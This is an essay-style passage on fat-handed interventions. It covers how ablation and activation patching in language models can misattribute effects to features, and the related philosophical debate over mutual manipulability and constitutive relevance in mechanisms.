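# The fat-handedness problem and causal claims from ablating and patching neural networks

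## What makes an intervention on a network clean or fat-handed

An intervention is fat-handed when it affects the outcome through something other than what the experimenter meant to change. The idea comes from causal inference theory, and philosophers of science have used it to argue about experiments on biological mechanisms. In 2024 the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner applied it to language models in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

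A language model is a network of many layers of simple units, usually called neurons. For each piece of text, the model computes a number for every neuron, called its activation. It passes these activations on to later layers, and the last layer predicts the next word. Suppose a researcher sets one neuron's activation to zero, runs the model again and gets a different prediction. The researcher then has to work out what caused the change.

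Setting a neuron to zero is an intervention on that neuron, but researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about the information they think it encodes. For example, they may want to claim that the model relies on the country named in a question. Whether the experiment supports that claim depends on what else changed when they set the neuron to zero.

### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward gave the best-known account of what such an experiment needs, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Woodward's theory ties causation to manipulation. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other variables stay fixed. "Intervention" is a technical term here. In the version that Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote, a variable I (think of a switch that the experimenter can throw) is an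 intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I switches off X's other causes, so that they no longer affect X's value.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that lies on a path avoiding X.

An intervention that meets all four conditions is surgical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a simple case that violates the condition about paths. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, but they recover faster because taking a pill has a placebo effect. Recovery is therefore correlated with the drug even though the drug doesn't cause it.

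The independence condition rules out a different mistake. Suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets a barometer's dial by hand to match. Storms will still follow low readings, although the dial doesn't affect the weather.

A fat-handed intervention is one that fails the third condition. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (2005), credits the name to Kevin Kelly. It refers to a chess player who reaches for one piece and knocks over others with a fat hand. Baumgartner and Gebharter define a fat-handed intervention as one that influences the effect along two or more causal paths. This definition should count only paths that split before reaching X, so that at least one bypasses X. If X itself affects Y by five different routes, the experiment is not defective, since all five go through X.

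How serious the problem is depends on the extra path from the manipulation to Y. Scheines calls a direct effect on Y fatal to causal inference. If the manipulation instead affects Y through another variable Z, the experimenter can still make the inference by checking whether X and Y remain associated after controlling for Z. This requires knowing about Z and being able to measure it.

### Ablation and activation patching

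Zeroing a neuron is a form of ablation, which Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, call the simplest kind of intervention on a network. As in the study of brain lesions, researchers disable a part and see what the system can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard replacing the activation with the neuron's average over a dataset as slightly more principled than zeroing it, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. Researchers can also resample, which means replacing the activation with its value from a run on a different input.

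Ablation is a blunt tool even before any philosophy comes in. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". While processing it, the model's activations carry a good deal of information at once: the text is in English, the landmark is the Colosseum, the sentence states a fact about a location. Wiping out an activation will disturb the output if the activation matters for any of these. Activation patching is an attempt to be choosier. It takes two prompts that differ in one respect and copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with three runs:

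- The model gets "The capital of France is" and answers "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
- The model gets "The capital of Germany is" and answers "Berlin".
- The model gets the Germany prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the France run.

If the third run moves toward "Paris", the component presumably carries information about the country that the model uses in answering. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the movement with logits, the raw scores from which the model derives its probabilities. Let D be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Berlin". The patching effect is then

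(D in the patched run − D in the Germany run) / (D in the France run − D in the Germany run).

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the France answer. The researcher then repeats this for many components to see which ones matter.

Ablation and patching can meet Woodward's conditions if X is the activation itself. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, represents a network as a deterministic causal model in which each layer is a function of the one before. Setting a neuron to zero replaces one equation in that model, and patching replaces the value of one variable during a single run.

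Overwriting an activation sets it to the new value and cuts it off from the earlier layers that would otherwise have determined it. The researcher's code changes nothing else, so every causal path from the intervention to a later change in the network runs through that activation.

In patching, the replacement values come from a prompt that the researcher chose to resemble the current one, so across a large set of prompts they may well correlate with other activations that affect the answer. This would violate independence. Comparing the patched and unpatched runs on the same prompt avoids the problem, because every cause of the output upstream of the patch or beside it has the same value in both runs.

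Experimenters can intervene on a single variable in a network with no side effects, which is rarely possible in biology. But the intervention only measures the effect of changing an activation from one particular value to another. Zhang and Nanda show how much the choice of values can matter. They compared two ways of corrupting a factual prompt in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject or swapping in a different subject. With noise, the effect of restoring activations in the model's feed-forward blocks had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapping.

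### When the target is a feature

The problem is harder when X is the information rather than the activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. Networks often encode a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern over many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Training determines these directions within a fixed set of neurons, and a direction need not line up with any single neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a single coordinate can cut across several meaningful directions. The same neuron may then fire for city names, date formats and programming terms. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

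Here is an illustration, far simpler than any real network. A layer has two neurons and encodes two features, f1 and f2, both present at strength 1. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the activations are

h = f1(1, 0) + f2(0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8).

Neuron 2 looks like an ideal target because only feature 2 activates it. Its activation would track feature 2 perfectly in recordings over thousands of inputs. Neuron 1 is messier because it responds to both features.

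Later layers have to separate the two features. They compute feature 2 as f2 = h2/0.8 and feature 1 as f1 = h1 − 0.75h2, where the subtraction removes feature 2's contribution to neuron 1. The output is y = 2f1 + f2 = 3.

Removing feature 2 and leaving feature 1 alone gives h = (1, 0) and y = 2, an effect of −1. Zeroing neuron 2 instead gives h = (1.6, 0). The reading of feature 2 falls to 0, as intended, but the reading of feature 1 rises to 1.6 because the later layers no longer have anything to subtract. The output becomes 3.2, an effect of +0.2. A researcher who treated the ablation as a test of feature 2 would get the sign of its contribution wrong and conclude that the feature slightly suppresses the output.

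| Manipulation | h | Reading of f1 | Reading of f2 | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| Remove feature 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Zero neuron 2 | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 | 0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Set neuron 2 to 0.4 | (1.6, 0.4) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 | +0.1 |
| Zero neuron 1 | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | −3.2 |

The +0.2 is the sum of the effects along two paths from the ablation to the output. One path goes through the reading of feature 2 and contributes −1. The other goes through the reading of feature 1 and contributes 2 × 0.6 = +1.2. If X is feature 2 as the later layers read it, the second path bypasses X, so the ablation is fat-handed.

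If X is neuron 2's activation, the same ablation is surgical and its result is correct. Substituting the two readings into the formula for y gives y = 2h1 − 0.25h2, so lowering neuron 2 by 0.8 raises the output by 0.2. The researcher makes a mistake only by treating the neuron's effect as the feature's effect.

Replacing neuron 2's activation with a value other than zero does not help. If feature 2 is present in half of all inputs, neuron 2 averages 0.4, and mean ablation changes the output by +0.1, whereas halving the feature would change it by −0.5. Patching neuron 2 alone also fails. A second input that lacks feature 2 but is otherwise identical supplies a value of 0 for that neuron, so the result is the same as with zero ablation. Copying both neurons from that input gives the correct change, −1. But if the second input also lacks feature 1, copying both neurons reduces the output to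 0, and the researcher has again changed two features at once. The patch must cover every neuron that the feature uses, and the two inputs must not differ in any other feature that matters.

(Neuron 1 shows that fat-handedness isn't the only thing that can go wrong. Zeroing it affects the output solely through the reading of feature 1, so there is no extra path. But that reading ends up at −0.6, below anything the layer would normally produce, and it still varies with neuron 2. The ablation has failed to switch off the other causes, and it overstates the effect of removing feature 1, which is −2.)

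The extra path in the example is the kind Scheines considers repairable. A researcher who knows how later layers read feature 1 can see that reading rise by 0.6 and subtract the +1.2 this causes to recover the −1. It is better to lower neuron 1 by 0.6 while zeroing neuron 2, which removes feature 2 along its own direction and leaves the reading of feature 1 unchanged.

Both repairs require knowing the directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the features in a trained network are usually unknown, and researchers have to estimate them from the activations or the weights.

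Real networks, unlike the example, also represent more features than they have dimensions, which Shi and colleagues call superposition. A linear reading can exactly separate two features in two dimensions, even when their directions overlap. But once features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a linear reading of one feature picks up traces of others. If two features share a single dimension, any linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, although a nonlinear one can do much better if the features are rarely present. This makes the repair harder, since subtracting a feature from the activations requires knowing how strongly it is present. The problem can also arise without superposition, because directions at right angles to each other still give polysemantic neurons if they aren't aligned with the neuron axes.

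The number of features a neuron serves varies widely. In *Signal in the Noise* (2025), more than a third of the strongly connected neurons were tied to only one or two groups of features, while a few "super-neurons" had over 500 connections. Silencing some of these super-neurons changed the output less than silencing neurons with fewer connections. Opposing effects that cancel, like the −1 and +1.2 above, would produce this pattern, but other causes might too. Either way, a small effect from ablating a neuron is weak evidence that the features it serves are unimportant.

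In the two-neuron case, two features at the same level change together, and finer tools could in principle prevent this. Philosophers have mostly disputed a cross-level form of fat-handedness, in which a manipulation changes a whole and its parts together and a finer tool would not help.

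## Why changing a whole always changes its parts: Romero, and Baumgartner and Gebharter

Cross-level fat-handedness comes up when researchers look for the parts of a system responsible for something the whole system does. Baumgartner and Gebharter use the Mimosa as an example, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches it. Cells in the pulvini, the joints at the base of the leaves, suddenly release potassium ions. This lowers the cells' turgor pressure (the water pressure that keeps them stiff), so their tissue collapses.

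Philosophers call such a system a mechanism, meaning a set of parts whose organised activities together make up some behaviour of the whole. Let W be the leaf movement, and let P1, P2 and P3 be the potassium release, the pressure drop and the tissue collapse. P1 causes P2, and P2 causes P3. Each of the three is also related to W, and this relation is usually called constitutive relevance.

W supervenes on P1, P2 and P3, so W cannot change unless at least one of them does. But one of them can change without W changing, since the cells could presumably release slightly more potassium without any difference in how the leaves move. A constituent must also lie within the whole in space and time, and it must make a difference to the whole's behaviour in some circumstances. A pigment that never makes a difference to the movement is part of the leaf but not a constituent of the movement.

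Most philosophers in this debate add that constitutive relevance is not causal. Craver and Bechtel (2007) give several reasons in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*. Causes are normally separate from their effects, but a part isn't separate from its whole. Causes also usually come before their effects, whereas a part acts while the whole does. Finally, causal dependence tends to run one way. The height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, for example, but the shadow doesn't affect the sun. A whole and its parts, by contrast, depend on each other.

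They borrow an example of the mistake from Patricia Churchland. A Betty Crocker cookbook correctly explained that microwaves speed up the molecules in food, but then said that the molecules rub together and produce heat by friction. The heat just is the motion of the molecules, so the motion doesn't produce it by friction.

A virus can kill a general in the ordinary causal way, despite its small size, because it is not one of her parts. If her heart fails, that failure causes her other organs to stop, which is causation among parts, and their stopping constitutes her death. Craver and Bechtel think that most apparent causation between levels can be separated into causation and constitution in this way. For instance, when someone starts a game of tennis, their muscle cells begin to use more glucose. Playing tennis consists partly of nerve signals reaching the muscles, and those signals, rather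 than the game as a whole, cause the cells to use more glucose.

### Craver's test

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test for finding constituents, called mutual manipulability. A part is constitutively relevant if changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. In the Mimosa, one could change the part with a drug that blocks potassium channels, and change the whole by touching the plant. Neuroscientists do both kinds of experiment. They damage or stimulate a brain region and observe the effect on behaviour, and they scan people's brains during a task.

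Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, describe a case in which Craver needs both directions of influence, from whole to part and from part to whole. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform mental tasks, so changing the whole changes the blood flow. But preventing the rise would not stop anyone from performing the task, so Craver excludes blood flow from the mechanism.

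Craver also wanted the manipulations in both directions to meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel summarises the objection to this requirement, which is that Craver uses a theory of causation to spell out a supposedly non-causal relation.

### Romero's triad

Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, presents the problem as three claims that seem inconsistent:

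- Woodward's theory of causation is correct, so if a surgical intervention on X changes Y, then X causes Y.
- Mutual manipulability is a correct account of constitutive relevance.
- Causation between levels is incoherent.

Suppose the potassium release passes Craver's test. Then intervening on the release changes the leaf movement, and intervening on the movement changes the release. By Woodward's theory, each causes the other, but the third claim rules out causation in either direction.

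Romero argues that the conflict is only apparent, because researchers can understand experiments across levels as fat-handed interventions. The touch sets off the potassium release and thereby brings about the movement that the release is part of. Because the touch does not cause the release by moving the leaves, it is not an intervention on the movement in Woodward's sense, and Woodward's theory does not imply that the movement causes anything in the cells.

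On this reading we can keep all three claims, but only if "changing the whole" in Craver's test means something less strict than the Woodward intervention he originally asked for.

### The proof

Baumgartner and Gebharter read the strict version literally and argue that no experiment could satisfy it. Suppose the potassium release, P1, is a constituent of the leaf movement, W.

1. Craver's test then requires a possible intervention I on W that also changes P1.
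2. By Woodward's first condition, I causes W. On Woodward's theory this means that manipulating I would change W.
3. W cannot change unless some part changes. Manipulating I therefore also changes at least one part, and by the same theory I causes that change too.
4. I could cause both changes in three ways. It could cause W, which then causes the change in the part. It could cause the change in the part, which then causes W. Or it could cause each of them along a separate path.
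5. If constitution is not causal, there is no causal step between W and a part in either direction. Only separate paths are left, so I is a common cause of W and the part.
6. If P1 is one of the parts that change, I reaches it by a path that bypasses W. This breaks Woodward's third condition, that every causal path from I to its effect must go through the target. If P1 does not change, I may be a proper intervention on W, but it gives no reason to think that P1 matters.

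The intervention that Craver's test requires therefore cannot exist, and the test implies that the potassium release is not a constituent of the leaf movement. The argument doesn't depend on this particular example, so if the test is right, nothing has any constituents.

Scheines handled an extra path by controlling for the variable it runs through. Here that would mean holding every part of the Mimosa's mechanism fixed while the leaves move, which supervenience makes impossible even with better instruments.

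How badly this damages Craver's account depends on whether his test is meant to be both necessary and sufficient for constitutive relevance, or only sufficient. Baumgartner and Gebharter treat it as both. Baumgartner and Casini point out that Craver sometimes presents it as merely sufficient. On that reading, the test doesn't imply that nothing has constituents, but it is useless because no part could pass it. They prefer the stronger reading because Craver uses the test to exclude things, as with blood flow. In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler accepts the impossibility result and looks for other empirical criteria.

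The proof covers interventions on the whole. In a footnote, Baumgartner and Gebharter reject the philosopher R. D. Glauer's claim that surgical interventions on a part with respect to the whole are also impossible. Supervenience only means that the whole can't change unless its parts do, so it allows an experimenter to change a part without changing the whole.

Changing a part alone does not satisfy Craver's test, which requires an intervention on the part that also changes the whole. Suppose a channel blocker stops both the potassium release and the leaf movement. If constitution is not causal, the blocker cannot have stopped the movement through a causal step from potassium to movement. After revising Woodward's theory, Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that every intervention that satisfies mutual manipulability is a common cause of whole and part, whichever the experimenter was aiming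 at. An experimenter can still sometimes change a part without changing the whole, but can never change the whole without changing any of its parts.

### Calling constitution causal

Besides Craver's test, the proof relies on supervenience, on the claim that constitution is not causal, and on Woodward's definitions of causation and intervention. Nobody in the debate wants to give up supervenience, but Bert Leuridan (2012) rejected the claim that constitution is not causal. As Baumgartner and Gebharter report his view, causal relevance can hold within a level or between levels, and constitutive relevance is causal relevance between levels.

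This blocks the proof. If W and P1 can cause each other, they can lie on a single causal path, and then a touch could affect the potassium through the movement. Baumgartner and Gebharter think Leuridan has a powerful case. Woodward's theory holds that manipulability of the right kind is causation, and Craver built his test from that same kind of manipulability.

The drawback is a very odd sort of causation. The leaf movement and the potassium release cause each other, and the same goes for the pressure and the tissue. The mechanism is then full of causal loops in which things that occupy the same place influence each other instantly. As Craver and Bechtel describe, if the part cannot act until the whole has made it act, and the whole cannot act until the part has, it is hard to see how either gets started.

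Most philosophers of mechanisms find this unacceptable, but that doesn't refute it. Craver and Bechtel admit that none of their arguments against causation between levels is decisive, and someone with enough confidence in Woodward's theory could conclude that causation is stranger than it seemed.

### Changing Woodward's definitions

Woodward had separate reasons to revise the definitions. In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner restates his earlier argument applying them to the mind. Suppose that a decision supervenes on a brain process without being identical to it, and that the brain process causes an arm to move. For the decision to cause the movement as well, it must be possible to intervene on the decision independently of the brain process, because the brain process affects the arm by a path that avoids the decision. But the decision can't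 change unless the brain process does, so no such intervention is possible, and under these definitions decisions never move arms. Baumgartner thought there must be something wrong with a theory of causation that settles the matter by definition.

Woodward (*Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, 2011) replied that arguments of this type make mistaken assumptions about what an experimenter should hold fixed. He does not write out his new definition of causation, so Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct the revised definitions partly from hints. An intervention on X may now reach Y by a path that avoids X, provided the path runs through something X supervenes on. A test of whether X causes Y no longer has to hold fixed the things X or Y supervenes on.

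Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, still argues that an intervention on an upper-level variable changes whatever realises it at the lower level, and that this doesn't make the realiser a confounder.

The exemption works well enough for the decision and the arm, where the effect is a further event, but it fails when the supposed effect is one of the whole's own parts. Under the revised definition, touching the Mimosa counts as an intervention on the leaf movement, and it changes the potassium release, so the leaf movement causes the potassium release. The channel blocker shows in the same way that the potassium release causes the leaf movement. Yet the two pass Craver's test, so they stand in a constitutive relation, which is not supposed to be causal. Woodward's 2003 definitions implied that there are no constituents. The 2011 definitions allow constituents,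 but imply that they both are and are not causally related to the whole.

Baumgartner and Gebharter remove the contradiction by adding a clause about time. X causes Y only if at least one possible intervention would change X at one time and Y at a strictly later time. An effect must be able to come after its cause, but it need not always do so. A whole and its parts fail this requirement because the parts act during the whole's behaviour. The pressure in the cells, for example, drops while the leaves are moving. The leaf movement and the potassium release therefore do not cause each other, although touching the plant still counts as an intervention on the movement. This makes Craver's test compatible with the view that constitution is not causal.

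The repair works only if "leaf movement" means the entire process from the potassium release onwards, so that the release falls within it. If it means only the visible folding, the release presumably comes slightly earlier, and under the new clause it could be an ordinary cause of the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter claim only that their definition suits causation in mechanisms, not that it gives good results in every context.

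### From defect to evidence

The repaired account is consistent, but it means the experiments provide little evidence about constitution. If the leaf movement and the potassium release do not cause each other, any intervention that changes both must cause both. That fat-handed intervention is already enough to explain why they change together.

If a switch controls both a lamp and a fan, flipping it changes both, but that doesn't make the lamp part of the fan. Baumgartner and Gebharter compare two models of the Mimosa. In both, the experimenter's manipulations cause the leaf movement and the events in the cells, but only one adds that the events in the cells constitute the movement. The models predict the same correlations under every manipulation, so mutual manipulability can't decide between them.

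They propose treating repeated failure to change the whole without changing its parts as evidence of constitution. Someone who kept trying would sooner or later find a way to stop the fan without affecting the lamp, for example by grabbing the blades. But if the events in the cells constitute the leaf movement, nobody will find a way to change the movement without affecting the cells. Researchers should therefore keep looking for new causes of the movement. One might also affect the potassium release, another the pressure, another the tissue. If every cause they find affects at least one of the parts, the model with constitution explains why, while under the pure common-cause model it would be a coincidence.

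Baumgartner and Gebharter turn this into a fat-handedness criterion. A set of parts and a whole satisfy it if every intervention on the whole, in Woodward's 2011 sense, is a common cause of the whole and at least one part in the set. They propose that the parts are constitutively relevant to the whole if and only if they satisfy both this criterion and mutual manipulability. Nobody can change the whole surgically, which ruined Craver's original test but here counts in favour of constitution.

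The criterion could not identify constituents without mutual manipulability, since adding an idle part to the set would never make the set fail. Leaving out a real part can make it fail, however. Suppose the set contains only the potassium release and the pressure drop. A manipulation that acts directly on the tissue would change the leaf movement and nothing in the set, so the set would fail even though both of its members are constituents. A researcher who finds an apparently surgical cause of the whole could therefore conclude either that the parts do not constitute the whole or that the list of parts is incomplete.

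Experiments can't conclusively show that the criterion is met, because it covers every possible intervention on the whole and researchers can try only some of them. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore describe the support as inductive and always prone to error. The strength of that support also depends on how researchers tried to change the whole without changing its parts. For example, they could flip the switch in a hundred different ways without learning whether the fan can stop by itself.

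Baumgartner and Gebharter present all this as a consistent account of constitution with empirical content. They do not claim that it matches how scientists identify parts. Showing that would take case studies, which they had not begun.

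## Whether fat-handed experiments can still identify a mechanism's parts

Researchers can never finish testing the fat-handedness criterion, so philosophers have looked for an account that would let a few experiments show that a brain region is part of the mechanism for memory or language.

### Dependence without causation

Kästner (2017), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Neuroscience*, examines the experiments and other manipulations that researchers use to explain phenomena like these. The chapter *Fixing Interventionism* proposes a weaker reading of Woodward's theory, called difference making interventionism. On this reading, if manipulating one thing changes another, there is some dependence between them that matters for explanation but need not be causal.

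On this reading, researchers can't distinguish causal from constitutive dependence by intervention alone. They need further information, such as whether one thing lies inside the other. In *Intervening into mechanisms*, Kästner and Andersen (2018) hold that interventions in Woodward's own, stricter sense uncover only causal relations.

Kästner also argues, in *Interventionism's Short-Sightedness*, that philosophers pay too much attention to interventions, even when they only want to understand causal inference. The book discusses what Kästner calls mere interactions and catalogues experiments that involve them. Researchers do manipulate things for purposes other than Woodward's. Someone who stains a slice of brain tissue to make its cells visible changes the tissue but isn't testing whether one variable affects another.

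The weaker reading may still claim too much, since one switch can change a lamp and a fan without either depending on the other. Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), do not discuss Kästner, but their argument applies to any inference from joint change to dependence. They point out that causal experiments are often ambiguous too, because researchers can't control every background influence, but that under ideal conditions an experimenter could settle the matter by acting on the suspected cause alone. Ideal conditions don't help with constitution, because the manipulation itself confounds the data. They conclude that no crucial experiment for constitution is possible.

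### Parts that nobody can decouple from the whole

Their alternative, the No De-Coupling theory, develops the fat-handedness criterion. A part is constitutively relevant to a whole if and only if it belongs to some set of parts that meets four conditions:

- Everything in the set lies within the whole in space and time.
- Every cause of the whole also causes a change in at least one member of the set.
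- Removing any member would break this coupling.
- The coupling survives however many further causes of the whole researchers take into account.

The third condition, minimality, excludes parts that don't contribute to the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini use the example of a cruising car. An accident can stop the car and warp its ashtray, but it also damages the engine, so researchers can drop the ashtray from the set of parts and every cause of the car's movement will still change at least one remaining part. They can drop the air conditioning for the same reason, since the engine drives it.

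Minimality answers Krickel's 2018 objection to Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion. Hitting a moving car with a huge hammer stops the car and breaks the windshield, and Krickel saw nothing in the criterion to prevent the windshield from counting as a constituent of the driving. Minimality excludes the windshield, but it may exclude too much. Starting the engine also sets the transmission and the wheels in motion, so the engine, too, seems removable from a set that contains the wheels. Baumgartner and Casini count the engine as a constituent, and it isn't obvious how their condition avoids excluding it.

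Krickel also objects that Romero's version of the fat-handedness approach is too strict, because it requires every intervention on a constituent to change the whole, and a part can change without the whole changing. Baumgartner and Gebharter's version avoids this problem. But Krickel argues that in both versions every manipulation that reveals a constituent acts on the whole and the part at once, so the difference between top-down and bottom-up experiments disappears.

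Craver uses that difference to exclude background conditions. People can't complete a word from its first few letters unless their heart is beating, but changing how they complete words doesn't change their heartbeat, so Craver leaves the heart out of the mechanism. Minimality might exclude the heart too, since stopping it also changes the brain, but without using the distinction that Craver drew from neuroscience.

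Krickel's most interesting complaint is that these approaches represent the whole with a single variable. An action potential, the electrical pulse in a nerve cell, rises, peaks and falls, then the cell enters a recovery period, and different components matter at different stages. A researcher who learns only that some channel is relevant to "the action potential" hasn't learned which stage it helps to explain.

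Krickel also doubts that scientists make the long inductive inference these approaches require, and Baumgartner and Casini give no general rule for when to stop testing.

### Surgical within each level

Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel argue in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* that a single fat-handed experiment can establish constitution if it is precise enough.

They first explain why Woodward's exemption for the things on which a whole supervenes can't help identify the whole's constituents. To know whether the exemption covers a particular part, a researcher must already know whether that part is a constituent, which the experiment was meant to establish.

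Their own restriction doesn't mention supervenience. An intervention on a part P with respect to a whole W is horizontally surgical if:

1. It causes P.
2. If it changes both P and W, the two changes happen simultaneously.
3. It directly causes at most one behaviour on each level below W.

Here, a mechanism's parts form one level, and the parts of those parts form the next level down. The third condition allows one direct change per level because changing a transistor necessarily changes something inside it.

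One example is an amplifier with two transistors in series, whose gains together make up the overall gain. A heat sink cools the first transistor, and a broken heat sink sits disconnected beside the second. Applying a voltage changes the amplifier's gain and warms the working heat sink, but the second condition fails because the sink warms only after the transistor has operated. A hammer blow that smashes the broken sink and a transistor may change the gain and the sink together, but it violates the third condition because it directly changes two behaviours on the same level.

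Baumgartner and colleagues need three principles, besides the requirement that constituents lie within the whole, to show that a horizontally surgical intervention reveals a constituent. The first, universal constitution, is that any change in a whole comes with a simultaneous change in at least one of its constituents on every lower level. (They make an exception for a fundamental level, if there is one.) The second is that simultaneous changes can't cause each other. The third is that if A happens at the same time as B, and B at the same time as C, then A happens at the same time as C.

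The proof then works by elimination. Suppose a needle pinches the hippocampus of a rat navigating a water maze, and the pinch simultaneously changes the hippocampus's mapping of the maze and the oxygen level in one of its blood vessels. Suppose also that the oxygen level is not a constituent of the mapping.

1. By universal constitution, some real constituent on the same level as the oxygen, say the firing of certain neurons, changed at the same time as the mapping.
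2. The firing and the oxygen level therefore changed at the same time as each other.
3. Neither change caused the other, so the needle caused both directly.
4. The needle directly changed two behaviours on one level, so it was not horizontally surgical.

Any intervention that changes both the whole and a non-constituent will fail in this way, so if a horizontally surgical intervention changes both the whole and a part, that part must be a constituent.

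The new argument can treat one experiment as conclusive, even though Baumgartner and Casini had ruled out crucial experiments, because it uses stronger assumptions. Universal constitution guarantees that something on the level constitutes the change, which rules out the pure common-cause model before the experiment starts. The experiment only has to identify which part does. Anyone who doubts that constitution exists as a separate relation will reject that assumption.

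The condition is also hard to check. A researcher has to know that the needle directly changed nothing else at that level, and measure time finely enough to distinguish a simultaneous change from a slightly later effect. Someone who recorded oxygen but overlooked the neurons could easily credit the wrong part. So the proof helps most when researchers already have a fairly complete list of what might change.

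Baumgartner and colleagues are cautious about turning their sufficient condition into a definition because some constituents may not permit a horizontally surgical intervention. Woodward's theory of causation faces a similar difficulty, since the moon causes the tides but nobody can physically intervene on the moon alone with respect to the tides.

### Intervening on stages of the whole

In 2018, Krickel proposed solving this problem by dividing the whole's behaviour into stages. In the Morris water maze, a mouse swims through an opaque liquid until it finds a hidden platform. Activity in the hippocampus overlaps with the whole swim, so it can't cause the swim as a whole. But an earlier stage of the swim can cause the hippocampal activity, and that activity can cause a later stage, because these events don't overlap.

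A part's activity is then constitutively relevant to the whole's behaviour if it lies within that behaviour, some stage of the behaviour causes it, and it causes some stage in turn. Putting the mouse into the pool at a different place would change what the hippocampus does a little later. Changing the hippocampal activity would change when the mouse finds the platform. The stomach normally fails both tests. (If one mouse had a stomach that growled whenever it swam fast, and the growling affected its movements, the growling would be constitutively relevant for that mouse.)

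This restores the difference between top-down and bottom-up experiments, and in principle one of each is enough. It also lets researchers find out which stage a part affects. But the definition concerns particular events, and nobody can intervene on a swim that is already over. Krickel therefore suggests comparing swims that differ only in the starting place or the hippocampal activity, and repeating this with many mice to reach a general conclusion. If a component is active from the first stage, Krickel subdivides that stage until part of it comes before the component's activity.

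*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the Brains blog, objects that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, so an argument that implies they are impossible must contain a mistake. Scientists certainly do these experiments, but it is harder to say what they are manipulating when they describe themselves as manipulating the whole.

Craver has since given an answer close to Krickel's. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), use the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. The touch is the input and the backward movement is the output. In between, touch-sensitive neurons such as one called ALML fire and pass signals on towards the muscles. A researcher who "manipulates the whole" is tapping the worm's head, and one who "measures the whole" is checking whether it backs up.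 Craver and colleagues describe three experiments:

- Tap the head while inhibiting the neuron, and see whether the reversal changes or fails to happen.
- Stimulate the neuron directly, and see whether the worm reverses.
- Tap the head, and record the neuron while the worm reverses.

Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the neuron's activity to be of the same kind in all the experiments and to fall within overlapping ranges. For example, brushing the head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill it, but no amount of brushing produces firing extreme enough to do so. These experiments therefore don't show that faster firing is a step between brushing and cell death. Craver and colleagues admit that they can't yet state in general what counts as the same kind of activity or as sufficient overlap.

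A component that passes all these tests lies causally between the input and the output, and in their view constitutive relevance is this causal betweenness. No experiment has to intervene on the whole with respect to its own parts, so the proof of impossibility does not apply. They also think that talking about fat-handedness obscures the issue. An extra path is a problem when a manipulation happens to change two variables that could each have produced the effect, but a whole and its part are not independent alternatives of this kind.

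### What Craver's critics still reject

The two sides now agree on a good deal. Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts in the way the 2007 test required. Baumgartner and Casini, replying in 2025, accept that the redescribed experiments are possible and that a component that passes them lies on a causal path from input to output.

Baumgartner and Casini deny that this amounts to constitution as Craver originally understood it. On the new account, the phenomenon is the relation between touch and reversal. Tapping the worm changes the input but not that relation. To change the relation, a researcher would have to do something like rewire the worm's brain. Looking for constituents then becomes an ordinary search for the steps in a causal chain, and Baumgartner and Casini see no separate, non-causal kind of explanation left. They suspect, without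 arguing the point in detail, that Krickel's account has the same problem.

Craver and colleagues still deny that a part causes its whole or that a whole causes its parts, and Krickel insists that only the manipulability is causal. Everyone in this debate agrees about what causes what inside the worm, so this part of the dispute is largely about whether to call a step in a causal process a non-causal relation.

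The objection to "causal betweenness" is more substantial. If it only means lying on a causal path, then the recording experiment together with either of the others is enough, and matching has no work to do. If it means that influence must actually be able to travel from input to output through the component, the experiments aren't enough. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with two routes from input to output, one of them through the component, in which the results depend on background conditions:

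| Background | Does the input affect the component? | Does the component affect the output? | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No, it is already active | Yes | Inhibiting it |
| Second | No | Yes | Stimulating it |
| Third | Yes | No, the output depends on the other route | Recording from it |

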